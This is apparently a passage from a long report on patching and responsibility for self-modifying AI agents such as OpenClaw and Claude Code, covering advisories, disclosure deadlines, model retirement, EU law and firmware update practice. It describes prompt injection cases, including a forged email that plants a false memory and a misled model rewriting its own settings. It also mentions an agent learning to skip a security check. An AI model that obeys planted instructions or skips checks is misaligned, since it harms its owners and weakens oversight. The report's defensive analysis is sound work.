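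Many OpenClaw advisories had no CVE record. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) reports that VulnCheck offered to assess 170 of them for CVE numbers. One OpenClaw maintainer replied that GitHub's advisories were fine for now. MITRE, which helps to run the CVE programme, rejected the request because the procedure is meant for individual flaws. Alexandre Dulaunoy, who leads security research at CIRCL, asked why anyone needs a CVE number when a documented, accessible GitHub advisory exists. Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore thought disclosure might be heading that way, but said that many organisations still ignore anything without a CVE number. While they do, OpenClaw owners are safer if a flaw has both a GitHub advisory and a CVE number.

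### What an agent advisory should contain

An advisory only needs to tell owners which version to upgrade to when a flaw leaves nothing behind. If an attacker could have changed the agent, the advisory should also explain how owners can tell whether their copy was at risk, which stores the attacker could have written to, how to inspect those stores, and which credentials to replace.

Few of the published notices cover all of this. OpenClaw's advisory for CVE-2026-25253, which OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) reproduces, describes what an attacker could do but gives no instructions for cleaning up. The only solution in GitLab's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) is to upgrade. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) concerns a Claude Code flaw that let an attacker reach files outside the working folder. It tells users that automatic updates delivered the fix and that Anthropic forced old versions to update.

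| Notice | Who was at risk | What may have changed | How to inspect it | Credentials to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25253, OSV | Anyone who had signed in to the control page | Settings, and anything a command can alter | Not covered | Not covered |
| CVE-2026-25253, University of Toronto | Users of old versions who visited untrusted sites | Settings | Check logs for changed settings and commands | Tokens and other credentials |
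| CVE-2026-33579, GitLab | Everyone on an earlier version | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| CVE-2025-54794, GitLab | Users with a similarly named folder and untrusted text in the conversation | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| RufRoot, Ruflo's guidance | Operators whose bridge outsiders could reach | Conversations and learned patterns | Check both for tampering | AI service keys |

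The omissions matter most for CVE-2026-33579. The fix stops anyone from wrongly approving another device, but a device approved before the update may still have administrator access. Unless the new version cancels old approvals, which neither the CVE record nor GitLab's entry mentions, owners need to review their list of paired devices and remove any they don't recognise.

OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, another OpenClaw advisory, is more helpful on stores. It describes a flaw that let a misled model make lasting changes to the agent's settings, and lists the kinds of settings at risk, such as those for memory, running commands and forwarding credentials. An owner can compare these settings with an old backup.

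Owners can't always establish whether an attack happened. A Ruflo operator can check whether a firewall blocked the open ports, but that is no help with CVE-2026-25253, because the attack went through the owner's own browser. OpenClaw also writes its gateway logs to a temporary folder by default, and many computers empty that folder when they restart. An advisory should therefore ask owners to save their logs before doing anything else. A few more sentences would have covered the rest for CVE-2026-25253:

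> You may be affected if you opened an untrusted link while signed in to the control page on any version before 2026.1.29, even if your agent was not exposed to the internet. Save your logs and transcripts, then update. Replace the gateway token and any keys for models or chat services stored on the machine. Compare your approval, sandbox and tool settings with an older backup. Check any memory files, skills and scheduled tasks that have changed since you installed the agent, because an attacker who can run commands can edit them.

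Writing this for each of 470 advisories would be a lot of work, and owners would soon stop reading them. Makers could reserve it for flaws that allow lasting changes, and automate part of the inspection. OpenClaw already has a security audit command that checks access rules, network exposure, file permissions and plugins. A similar command could list every memory and skill that changed while the copy was vulnerable. The operator checklist covers credentials, logs, transcripts and settings, and could add memory files.

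### Is prompt injection a vulnerability?

According to OpenClaw's security guidance, the developers usually close reports of "prompt-injection-only chains" without action unless the attack also gets past a real boundary, such as an access check or a sandbox. They treat anyone who can change OpenClaw's settings and state files as a trusted operator, much as Anthropic fully trusts the user of the machine.

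This rule is reasonable because hostile text can mislead any current model to some extent, and a harness maker can't release a version that fully prevents this. A CVE record for prompt injection in general would cover every agent and have no fixed version. Developers who receive hundreds of reports also need a way to choose the ones they can fix.

GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr shows what OpenClaw counts as a vulnerability. The agent could use a tool to change its own configuration, except for a list of settings that the developers had barred the model from changing. When they added new settings to the product, they left some sensitive ones off the list. An attack would still begin with prompt injection, but OpenClaw accepted the flaw as a vulnerability because a safeguard had failed.

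Under the same rule, the forged email that planted a false memory in OpenClaw would probably not qualify, because the agent only used a memory tool it was allowed to use. The owner would get no advisory about the planted instruction. Only 11 of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues studied concerned the text the model reads, but this count is a poor measure of how common attacks through that text are, because OpenClaw closes most reports of them under this rule.

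Whether Anthropic treats a reported flaw in Claude Code as a vulnerability depends largely on whether the user consented. It accepted Check Point's reports about settings files that could take effect before the user had agreed to trust a project. In Cisco's demonstration, the user had approved the malicious package, so Anthropic held the user responsible, but it still gave memory files less authority. A maker can therefore fix a weakness without accepting that it was a vulnerability.

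Owners would benefit if makers decided separately whether to issue a CVE number and whether to warn people. Owners need to know about any known weakness that could have left lasting changes in an agent's learned state, whatever the maker calls it. They also need to know about bad behaviour that no attacker caused, such as an agent learning to skip a security check. Longpre and colleagues' broader notion of a flaw suits these cases better than a CVE record, which works best when a particular version contains the fix.

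### Embargoes and faster exploitation

An embargo protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. In spring 2026, researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributions for a flaw called Dirty Frag. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that others had found the flaw independently and broke the embargo within hours. It also describes a case in which AI turned a patch into a working exploit in 30 minutes, which used to take experienced engineers days.

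Even a hint about a flaw can now be enough for AI agents to find it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose own agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, and who could have exploited it well before the public patch. Looking beyond individual cases like this, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) examined disclosure and exploitation statistics and found that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

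Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has changed its rules in response. Since 2021 it had given makers 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 days to install the patch before it published the details. Silvanovich (2026) argues in *Policy and Disclosure* that the extra 30 days no longer help, because attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Her team now assumes that an exploit may exist as soon as a patch does. It also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, which leaves little time to negotiate over each one.

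Under its new policy, Google's Project Zero discloses bugs after 90 days, whether or not a fix exists (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*).

Project Zero may also have to reconsider how much it reveals early on. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team names the maker and the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw. These early notices were meant to encourage faster patching and don't describe the flaw, but attackers can use them to choose which products their agents search.

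Anthropic is making a similar change for flaws it finds in other makers' software. For reports from 1 January 2027, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for the rest. Anthropic is doing this because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, according to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026). The new limits are demanding. Anthropic took 61 days to fix its own API key flaw, which would have missed even the 45-day limit.

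Small projects may struggle more. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, describes a team that produced more than 100 critical findings in 48 hours, with people validating them. Anthropic tries to reduce the burden by including a candidate patch where it can and agreeing on a pace with maintainers before sending them many reports. This helps with ordinary code, but less with a flaw that depends on learned state, because the maker may spend much of the 30 days trying to obtain enough of the memory of an owner's agent to reproduce the flaw.

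Faster exploitation also weakens the case for vague advisories. Makers have often withheld details to give users time to update before attackers understood the flaw. If attackers can learn those details from the patch within minutes, an advisory that omits which memories and settings they could have changed mainly hurts owners. Makers should publish the cleanup instructions with the patch.

Shorter deadlines will also make some flaws public before a fix exists. An owner can then save a snapshot of the agent's learned state, turn off automatic memory and skill writing, and disable the vulnerable feature if possible. The agent will learn nothing new until the patch arrives, but it will be less likely to store a planted instruction, and the owner can compare its memory with the snapshot afterwards.

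## How long must fixes be supplied, and who answers for an altered copy?

A fix helps owners only if the maker issues it for the release they run. A release's support window is the period in which it receives security fixes. Long-term releases of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, get five years of standard fixes. Agent makers usually offer fixes for only weeks, and the company that hosts the model can withdraw it on its own schedule.

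EU laws now taking effect set longer minimum periods for supplying fixes and help determine who is responsible for software that has changed since its sale. They were written with updates and machine learning in mind, but none deals directly with an agent that edits its own instructions.

### Support for the harness

In 2026 OpenClaw introduced a release line for owners who don't want new features with every fix. According to OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS*, the developers publish an "extended-stable" release once a month by adding later security and reliability fixes to an older release. The first, 2026.6.33, combined version 2026.6.11 with fixes from newer versions. Each further fix raises the last number by one.

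According to the announcement, the developers support each line for at least a month and until they publish the next one. They describe this as a step towards official long-term support but don't say how long that support would last. Under OpenClaw's *Release policy*, a line instead retires when the main development version moves into the next month. If the next line were late, an owner could be without fixes for a while under the policy's wording, but not under the announcement's.

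The line includes the gateway, the official plugins on npm (a public package service) and the Docker images. It excludes the native apps and anything published through ClawHub, OpenClaw's public collection of add-ons. It also provides no support window for skills that the agent wrote.

OpenClaw can notify the owner that an extended-stable release is available, but never installs one automatically. Owners who run OpenClaw from source can't use extended-stable at all, and others can leave it by accident because installing the release through npm doesn't set the update channel. Because the owner has to start each update, extended-stable disturbs an agent's learned procedures less often, but leaves the agent exposed until the owner acts. That delay matters more now that attackers can sometimes turn a patch into a working attack within an hour.

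Anthropic's installation guide lists no comparable line for Claude Code. The default channel delivers each release immediately, and the "stable" channel delivers one that is typically about a week old, skipping releases with major faults. An owner who wants a fix has to move to a newer version. Administrators can set a minimum and maximum version, and Claude Code won't start outside that range. The minimum stops a company from running older versions with flaws that have since been fixed, but the maximum also blocks any fix with a higher version number. Hermes's updater likewise installs the newest release.

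Google's *Extended Stable channel* for Chrome gives managed browsers new features every eight weeks instead of every two, with security fixes every week. Google warns that complex security changes may reach only the regular channel, which it still recommends to anyone who puts security first. An agent maker would have the same problem if a fix depended on a redesigned memory system that the older release line did not have.

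### Retirement of the hosted model

An owner can keep an old harness on disk but loses access to a hosted model when its provider withdraws it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the corresponding pages from OpenAI and Google show how differently the providers handle withdrawals.

| Provider | Minimum notice | A case from late 2026 | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days | They fail |
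| OpenAI | Six months, or three for specialised models | GPT-4.1: three months | They fail |
| Google's Gemini API | No fixed period in its release notes | Gemini 3.7 Flash: none | A newer model answers them |

Anthropic has shortened its notice periods. In 2025, its *Model Deprecations* set a minimum of six months. The company now normally keeps a model available for at least a year after release, but an owner may learn the final date only two months ahead.

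OpenAI appears to have given less notice for shutting down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o than its own six-month minimum for generally available models. A user on OpenAI's forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice". *Deprecations* allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI lists no such reason for these two models. OpenAI may retire preview models with about two weeks' notice.

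Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to its successor on the day it announced the change, eight weeks after the model's general release. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reproduces notices that gave owners more warning, 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14 days for Gemini 4 Argon.

Two copies with the same harness and model can also lose that model on different dates and in different ways if their owners use different cloud services. Microsoft schedules a model's retirement for 18 months after its launch on Microsoft's service, but can retire it sooner if it has a security problem. On Google Cloud, requests to a retired model typically return an error instead of going to a successor, according to Google's May 2026 documentation.

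Owners can request either a fixed model version, which providers often call a snapshot, or an alias such as "gemini-flash-latest". Google can point the alias at a newer model at any time, and did so in January and May 2026. A fixed version stays the same until it is retired. Google then automatically routes requests for it to another model, so its name works much like an alias.

Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that a silent reroute is worse than a shutdown, because a shutdown causes an obvious error while a rerouted program keeps receiving answers from a different model. The argument is a good one when applied to an agent with months of learned state. But rerouting also makes neglected copies more secure by removing an old model that might be easier to mislead, without any action by the owner. A harness could combine some of the visibility of a shutdown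 with some of the security of a reroute by warning the owner early. OpenAI's model list includes an optional shutdown date that software can check.

### A new model with old notes

After a switch, the new model reads memories and skills that the old one wrote, some of which may refer to tools that no longer exist. When Google replaced its hosted Antigravity agent in September 2026, owners had 18 days to move to a version with different tools for creating and editing files. A capable model that read an old skill would probably find the replacement tool, but an owner's script that relied on the old tool names would fail until someone corrected it.

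Other notes may compensate for a weakness that the new model doesn't have. Suppose the old model often left out attachments, so the agent wrote itself a note to attach the latest report to every email. The old model followed the note loosely and didn't attach the report when writing to strangers. A new model that follows instructions more strictly might send the report to strangers too.

An owner can look for such problems by running the same tasks with each model, once with the learned state and once without it. Let B be the share of runs that end badly. The extra harm the notes cause under the new model is

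(B(new, notes) − B(new, no notes)) − (B(old, notes) − B(old, no notes))

Suppose the old model fails in 2 per cent of runs with the notes and 3 per cent without them, while the new one fails in 4 per cent with them and 1 per cent without. The new model is better without the notes, but the result is (4 − 1) − (2 − 3) = 4 percentage points, because the notes lower the old model's failure rate and raise the new one's. The owner has to run this comparison before the old model is retired and becomes unavailable.

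Learning stored in hosted weights can disappear. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions that customers have trained from it. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 mini will stop working on 14 January 2027. From 6 January, customers can't start new training jobs, so anyone who wants a replacement from OpenAI has to begin training it before then.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

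The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) applies to connected hardware and software that businesses supply on the EU market. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027. From then, makers must handle vulnerabilities for a support period that reflects how long people are expected to use the product. This period must be at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter, and makers must tell buyers the month and year support ends.

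OpenClaw's one-month line would not necessarily break this rule, because the five years apply to the product, not to each release. Under Article 13(10), a maker that has issued substantially modified versions can limit its fixes to the newest one. Users of older versions must be able to move to it for free, without extra costs for adjusting their hardware and software environment. An owner who spends two weeks correcting learned skills after an upgrade could argue that this is such a cost, but the article does not mention learned state, so the question is open.

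Makers must also provide security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible. Where applicable, they must install those fixes automatically by default, with a way to opt out. The agent products each meet part of this requirement. OpenClaw's extended-stable line separates fixes from features but leaves installation to the owner, while Claude Code's native version updates itself but delivers fixes and features together.

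Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report attacks on their products, including products already on sale. A maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. It must also inform affected users.

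The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A maker may therefore still have to report a prompt injection attack, even though OpenClaw closes most reports that involve only prompt injection. If criminals were using email to plant instructions in many owners' agents, a commercial maker would be unwise to leave the attacks unreported because it had classed them as expected behaviour in its own policy.

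A substantial modification is a change after sale that affects the product's compliance with the Act's security requirements or alters its intended purpose. Anyone other than the manufacturer who makes such a change and then supplies the altered product on the market takes on the manufacturer's duties, at least for the part they changed. A consultant who removes an agent's approval checks and sells the result to clients could therefore count as its manufacturer, but an owner who changes a copy for their own use does not.

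The rules do not cover open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, and organisations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties than makers. Whether an agent project qualifies depends on how it is funded and distributed, as well as on its licence. A hosted model counts as part of the product only if the product needs it to function and the maker designed it or is responsible for it. Anthropic's models fit this description fairly well when Claude Code uses them, but less well under an independent harness whose owner chose the model.

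### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) deals more directly with learning, but its strictest rules cover only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An agent that sorts its owner's email is not normally high-risk. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, so anyone relying on a starting date needs to check the current consolidated text. The proposal did not change the definition of a substantial modification.

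Under that definition, a change is substantial if it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose, and the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, the check a system must pass before sale. A substantial change requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

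A provider could plan for a recruitment agent to learn which date format a company prefers, but planning for it to rewrite any of its skills in any way it finds useful would be much harder. Stating in the documentation that the agent "may learn from experience" would probably not be enough, since that doesn't specify the changes or their effect on performance.

Providers of high-risk systems must also protect them against data poisoning and deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence what a system learns next. Planted instructions and drift are closely related to these problems.

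A company that uses a high-risk system can become its provider by substantially modifying it, even if the company never shares the altered copy. A company can also become the provider of an ordinary assistant by giving it a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants. The Act doesn't specify who made the modification when an agent edits itself under its provider's default settings. The company could reasonably argue that the provider did, unless the company had asked for the edit or ignored the instructions for use.

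An owner who trains an adapter usually won't become the provider of a new general-purpose model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, that generally happens only if the added training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

### Product liability

The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act set obligations for makers, which authorities enforce. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers compensation for people who have been harmed. EU countries must have national rules in place by 9 December 2026, and these apply to products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

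The directive treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. A maker therefore can't escape liability merely by showing that an agent learned its harmful behaviour in the owner's home.

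Makers can usually defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification that was within their control. Control includes being able to supply updates. The directive does not itself require anyone to issue updates, and the recitals exclude liability if an owner fails to install an update the maker supplied.

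The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, and any data used professionally, even if the owner also uses it privately. Only natural persons can claim, and a privacy breach alone does not count. Like the Cyber Resilience Act, the directive excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects.

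### Planned changes to medical devices

American medical-device law has a more developed way to approve software that will change. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must normally review a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

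The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes. The modification protocol sets out the data, retraining method, tests with pass marks, and how updates will reach users. The impact assessment compares the device with and without each change, weighs benefits and risks, and covers the cumulative effect of several changes. The maker must also say whether each change will be automatic and whether it will be the same on all devices or adapted to a particular hospital or patient.

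Suppose a heart monitor that sounds an alarm at 120 beats per minute is meant to adapt to each patient. Its plan might let the threshold move between 110 and 130, based on at least two weeks of the patient's readings. Before using a new threshold, the monitor replays a fixed set of recorded emergencies and must detect at least 98 per cent of them. If it detects fewer, it keeps the old threshold and reports the failure. The clinic can see every change and restore the original value. Monitors will differ from patient to patient, but only within limits that the FDA has reviewed. The plan would not cover a later change to make the monitor diagnose a different disease.

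An agent's maker could borrow this structure. The maker's plan might allow an agent to change file names and report layouts in a bundled skill, but not destinations, permissions or the commands that send data. After each edit, the harness would run tests and restore the previous version if any failed. The plan could also require the updater to deliver security fixes to edited skills, which would have prevented the problem with the Hermes updater.

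Testing an agent this way would be expensive. To be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 per cent, the maker needs at least 299 runs without a failure. A monitor can replay 299 recordings quickly, but an agent would need 299 model runs after every small edit, and more after a change of model. It is also harder to set limits on sentences than to keep a number between 110 and 130. A maker would probably do better to enforce the most important limits in the harness, for example by blocking public uploads even when a skill includes instructions to make them.

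### An edited skill that misses a fix

Suppose a company sells an agent in the EU with an updater that follows Hermes's rule. As in the earlier example, the agent has added a line about dates to a bundled skill, so the updater skips the corrected version and uploaded reports stay public. The agent's owner, a small accountancy firm, has installed every update and never asked for the edit. In 2028, the agent publishes a client's accounts.

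| Text | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | The maker must fix flaws during the support period. The firm has not become a manufacturer. | Whether a fix that the maker's own updater skips counts as a fix supplied |
| AI Act | The high-risk duties don't apply to ordinary report uploads. | If the agent did high-risk work, whether the edit was planned and who made it |
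| Product Liability Directive | The firm can't claim under it, and a leak alone is not covered damage. | If a consumer suffered covered damage, whether the missed fix was within the maker's control |

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the maker could argue that it released the fix promptly, documented the updater's rule and offered a command to restore the skill. But it also designed the agent to edit bundled skills and the updater to skip edited ones, so the missed fix was foreseeable. An authority could reasonably conclude that the product failed the Act's requirement that vulnerabilities can be addressed through updates. The maker would have a better defence if its advisory had told owners to check for edited copies of this skill.

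The client is likely to turn to the accountancy firm first. If the accounts contain personal data, the firm has its own duties under EU data protection law, including reporting many breaches to the authority within 72 hours. The firm may then try to recover its losses from the maker, but whether it can depends on their contract and national law.

If the same updater leaves a home user with a faulty skill that deletes family photographs, the Product Liability Directive covers that kind of data loss. The maker could point to the recital about owners who don't install updates, but this owner did install the update, and the maker's software didn't apply part of it. A court would still have to decide whether the agent's edit was within the maker's control. I would be surprised if a maker that shipped the agent with skill writing on by default could show that it wasn't, though no court has yet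 ruled on such an edit under the new directive.

The result could change if the owner had asked for the edit, or had seen and ignored a clear warning that the skill lacked a security fix. National courts can reduce compensation when the injured person was also at fault. A line such as "user-modified (kept)" in an update log would be weak evidence of a clear warning.

### What makers and owners can fairly expect

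Makers have good reasons to keep support windows short. Each supported release needs its own fixes and tests. OpenClaw's full validation already covers nine combinations of installation and upgrade across three operating systems, so testing three older release lines with four models would mean 108 combinations (9 × 3 × 4). None of these tests would include any particular owner's notes. Model providers face similar costs. Anthropic would ideally keep every model available, but says the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number it serves. Old releases can also be hard to secure, as Google has warned about Chrome.

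Makers can add that owners want agents to keep what they learn and that a maker usually can't see which skills a copy has changed. A company with its own administrators can pin skills, restrict the agent's permissions and review its edits.

Owners complain instead that they may have spent a year correcting an agent, and that two months is not long to test those corrections with a new model while running a business. They also never chose many of the edits that block fixes. An owner who installs every update and sees the newest version number has done what makers have taught people to do for decades.

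Responsibility should fall mostly on whoever could have prevented the harm. The maker should answer for bundled skills, for edits that its default settings allow the agent to make, and for an updater that leaves known flaws in place. The owner should answer for changes they requested and fixes they knowingly refused. A provider that reroutes a model without adequate warning should share responsibility for failures that testing would have found. Makers would have to do more than their current policies require, but they could meet much of this responsibility by delivering security fixes to edited skills and saving the old versions.

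It also requires evidence of who made an edit. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can order a maker to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented a plausible case. If the maker does not comply, the court must presume the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. A harness that records whether each change came from the owner, the agent or an update would protect careful makers as well as owners. If it stores only a hash, neither side can show who added the line about dates.

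## What do firmware and network devices show about updating altered machines?

Firmware is the software built into a device such as a phone, router or firewall. Device makers have long had to update machines they can't inspect, including some that intruders have already altered. They have good ways to stop a device from installing or starting software they didn't release, and agent makers could use most of these for the harness. These methods are much less effective against changes to files that an update preserves, and intruders have repeatedly used such files to keep their access.

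### Signed images and two slots

A maker usually distributes firmware as an image, a file containing all of the device's built-in software. The maker computes the image's hash and signs it with a private key, and each device holds the matching public key. When a device downloads an image, it computes the hash itself and compares it with the signed one. If anyone has changed a single byte, the hashes differ and the device refuses the image. Signing therefore stops an outsider who controls the network or the download server from supplying altered firmware. An old image with known flaws still passes this check, because its signature is genuine.

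A genuine update can also fail halfway. If a phone loses power while overwriting its only copy of the operating system, it may never start again. To prevent this, many phones have two sets of storage partitions, slot A and slot B, as the Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* explains. While the phone runs from slot A, the updater writes the new version to slot B and then restarts the phone from slot B. If the new version doesn't work, the phone can return to slot A, which the update has not changed.

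Both slots share one copy of the owner's photos, messages and app data. OpenClaw's sealed releases and Hermes's containers similarly separate the harness from what the agent has learned, so returning to the old harness doesn't remove anything the agent learned under the new one.

### Old versions and start-up checks

The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* describes an attack that works even when the update process is secure. An attacker who has temporary control of a phone installs an older, more vulnerable version of Android, restarts the phone and uses a flaw in that version to gain permanent control. Checking the signature doesn't prevent this, because the maker signed the old version too.

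Rollback protection blocks this with a number that the maker raises after fixing a security flaw. Let r be the number in an image and s the number stored on the device. The device accepts the image only if

r ≥ s

Suppose versions 5 and 6 carry the number 2, and version 7 fixes a serious flaw and carries the number 3. Once a phone has stored the 3, it refuses versions 5 and 6. According to a copy of Android's documentation on GitLink, the phone keeps the stored number in tamper-evident storage, which makes it hard for an attacker to lower the number unnoticed. A phone with two slots should store the new number only after the new version has started successfully. Otherwise, if the new version failed to start, the phone would refuse to fall back to the old one.

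Intruders have also attacked network equipment by installing old software versions. Decipher (2026) reports that on 25 February 2026 Cisco fixed a flaw in Catalyst SD-WAN, its software for managing company networks. Cisco Talos, the company's threat research team, traced attacks using the flaw back to at least 2023. The intruders probably gained full control by installing an older version, exploiting a flaw from 2022 and then restoring the original version, so an administrator who later checked the version number would have seen nothing unusual.

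Device makers don't always make full use of rollback protection. Copperhead, which develops a security-focused version of Android, says they are reluctant to raise the number that blocks older releases, possibly because they want to test those releases on the same devices. Agent makers may be even more reluctant, since owners often want to go back when a new release breaks something.

Verified start-up applies signature checks to software already on the device. A small built-in program checks the next program before starting it, that program checks the operating system, and the operating system checks its own files against signed hashes as it reads them. The device won't run altered files, so an intruder can't use them to keep control after a restart. The checks don't cover the owner's data, and they can miss code that exists only in a running device's working memory.

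### The Update Framework and SUIT

If a maker signs everything with one key, anyone who steals that key can send malicious updates to every device. The Update Framework, an open design for update systems, reduces this risk by dividing the work among four roles with separate keys, described in its *Roles and metadata*.

| Role | What it signs | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that the other roles may use | A stolen key staying valid, since root can replace it |
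| Targets | The hash and size of each available file | Devices accepting altered files |
| Snapshot | The current version of each targets list | An attacker combining lists from different dates |
| Timestamp | The current snapshot, for a short period | An attacker passing off old lists as current |

All of these lists have expiry dates. Suppose a maker releases a security fix on 5 May, but an attacker who controls a device's connection keeps sending it the lists from 4 May. Every signature is valid, so without expiry dates the updater would report that the device was up to date. The Update Framework calls this an indefinite freeze attack. If the timestamp expires after a day, the updater can detect the problem by 6 May. The framework also guards against an attacker who raises the version numbers so far that every later genuine release looks old.

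The maker has to sign new timestamps constantly, so the timestamp key is normally on a connected server, where it is easier to steal. A thief with only that key could hide new releases but couldn't sign a malicious one. The root keys can stay offline, and the maker can require several people to sign with them. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular signing "by far the most controversial part of TUF" because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. That threat is more serious now because attackers exploit new patches so quickly that hiding a fix for even a few days would give them plenty of time. Car makers use Uptane, an extension of TUF.

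Small devices such as sensors need a simpler way to handle updates. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, has designed a compact format for them called SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things). Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates*, specify a manifest, which is a signed description of the new software, where to find it and which devices it suits. The device checks that the signature is valid, that the manifest isn't older than the last one it accepted, and that it applies to this maker and model, because genuine firmware meant for a different model could disable the device. It then downloads the image, compares the hash and installs it. The IESG, the IETF's steering group, has approved the format as a Proposed Standard.

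A manifest can also require a component already on the device to have a particular hash before the update continues. Sensors of the same model and version would normally all pass this check. An agent that had edited the skill being checked would fail, and its updater would have the same choice that Hermes and OpenClaw have now.

### Patches that left the intruder's changes in place

In early 2021, several hacking groups exploited unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, which companies run for email. They left web shells on the servers, small scripts that let an outsider send commands through a web page. A web shell doesn't need the original flaw, so it keeps working after the owner installs the patch. Hunton (2021) reports that owners removed web shells from thousands of machines, but the FBI found that hundreds remained in the United States at the end of March, despite a joint government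 advisory on 10 March.

On 13 April, with a court's approval, the FBI copied as many of the remaining web shells as it could and used the shells to send commands that made the servers delete them. The Justice Department warned that owners might still have to install the patch and expel intruders from their networks. The practical lesson is to search for changes after patching. Removing the changes safely was unusually easy in this case because a web shell is a separate file that serves only the intruder. A false sentence in an agent's profile of its owner may be harder to remove safely because it may be surrounded by true ones.

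On 6 June 2023, Barracuda Networks told customers to replace compromised Email Security Gateways, devices that screen a company's email, "regardless of patch version level". On 19 May, it had identified a flaw that attackers were exploiting, and it sent a patch to all affected devices the next day, according to Krebs on Security (2023). TechTarget's *Barracuda Replace vulnerable ESG devices immediately* reports that it released another patch on 21 May. But the attacks had begun in October 2022, and ITPro's *FBI alerts Barracuda customers after ineffective patch* explains that the company could not guarantee it had removed the malware.

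Barracuda's advice suggests replacing a machine when nobody can show that a repair has worked. Rapid7's *CVE-2023-2868* (2023) notes that the advice applied to physical devices, which customers had to disconnect and exchange. Replacing an agent's harness is much easier, but reusing the old memory folder may bring back the intruder's changes.

The closest precedent for a planted memory is probably a 2025 case involving FortiGate firewalls. Attackers exploited three older flaws and left a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, in a folder of language files for the firewall's remote-access page. Anyone who knew where the link was could read the firewall's files, including its full configuration, without logging in. Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at (2025), reports that Fortinet's patches for the three flaws did not remove the link. NCSC Ireland (2025) adds that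 the link evaded detection because it was in the user filesystem.

The Shadowserver Foundation, which tracks compromised devices on the internet, identified several thousand affected firewalls worldwide, and CERT.at counted up to 840 in Austria. A maker can write an update that deletes such a link once it knows where to look, but attackers still have any information they already read. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned that attackers might have obtained credentials and keys, so owners needed to replace them.

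Stolen credentials can be useful for a long time. *Unit 42 Uncovers PEERSTITCH, a Stealthy FortiGate Implant* (Gott and Westfall, 2026) describes a break-in that began with a flaw in one FortiManager, a device that manages firewalls. In September 2024, attackers used it to copy the settings, credentials and keys of more than 500 firewalls that a telecommunications provider ran for itself and its clients. Much later, they logged in with valid accounts whose passwords they had cracked, according to IntelFusions' *Hackers turn one FortiManager into keys to 500 firewalls* (2026). Patching the FortiManager after the theft could not have stopped those logins, but changing the passwords could have. The investigators did not confirm that the attackers had entered the clients' networks.

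### Cisco firewalls that stayed compromised after patching

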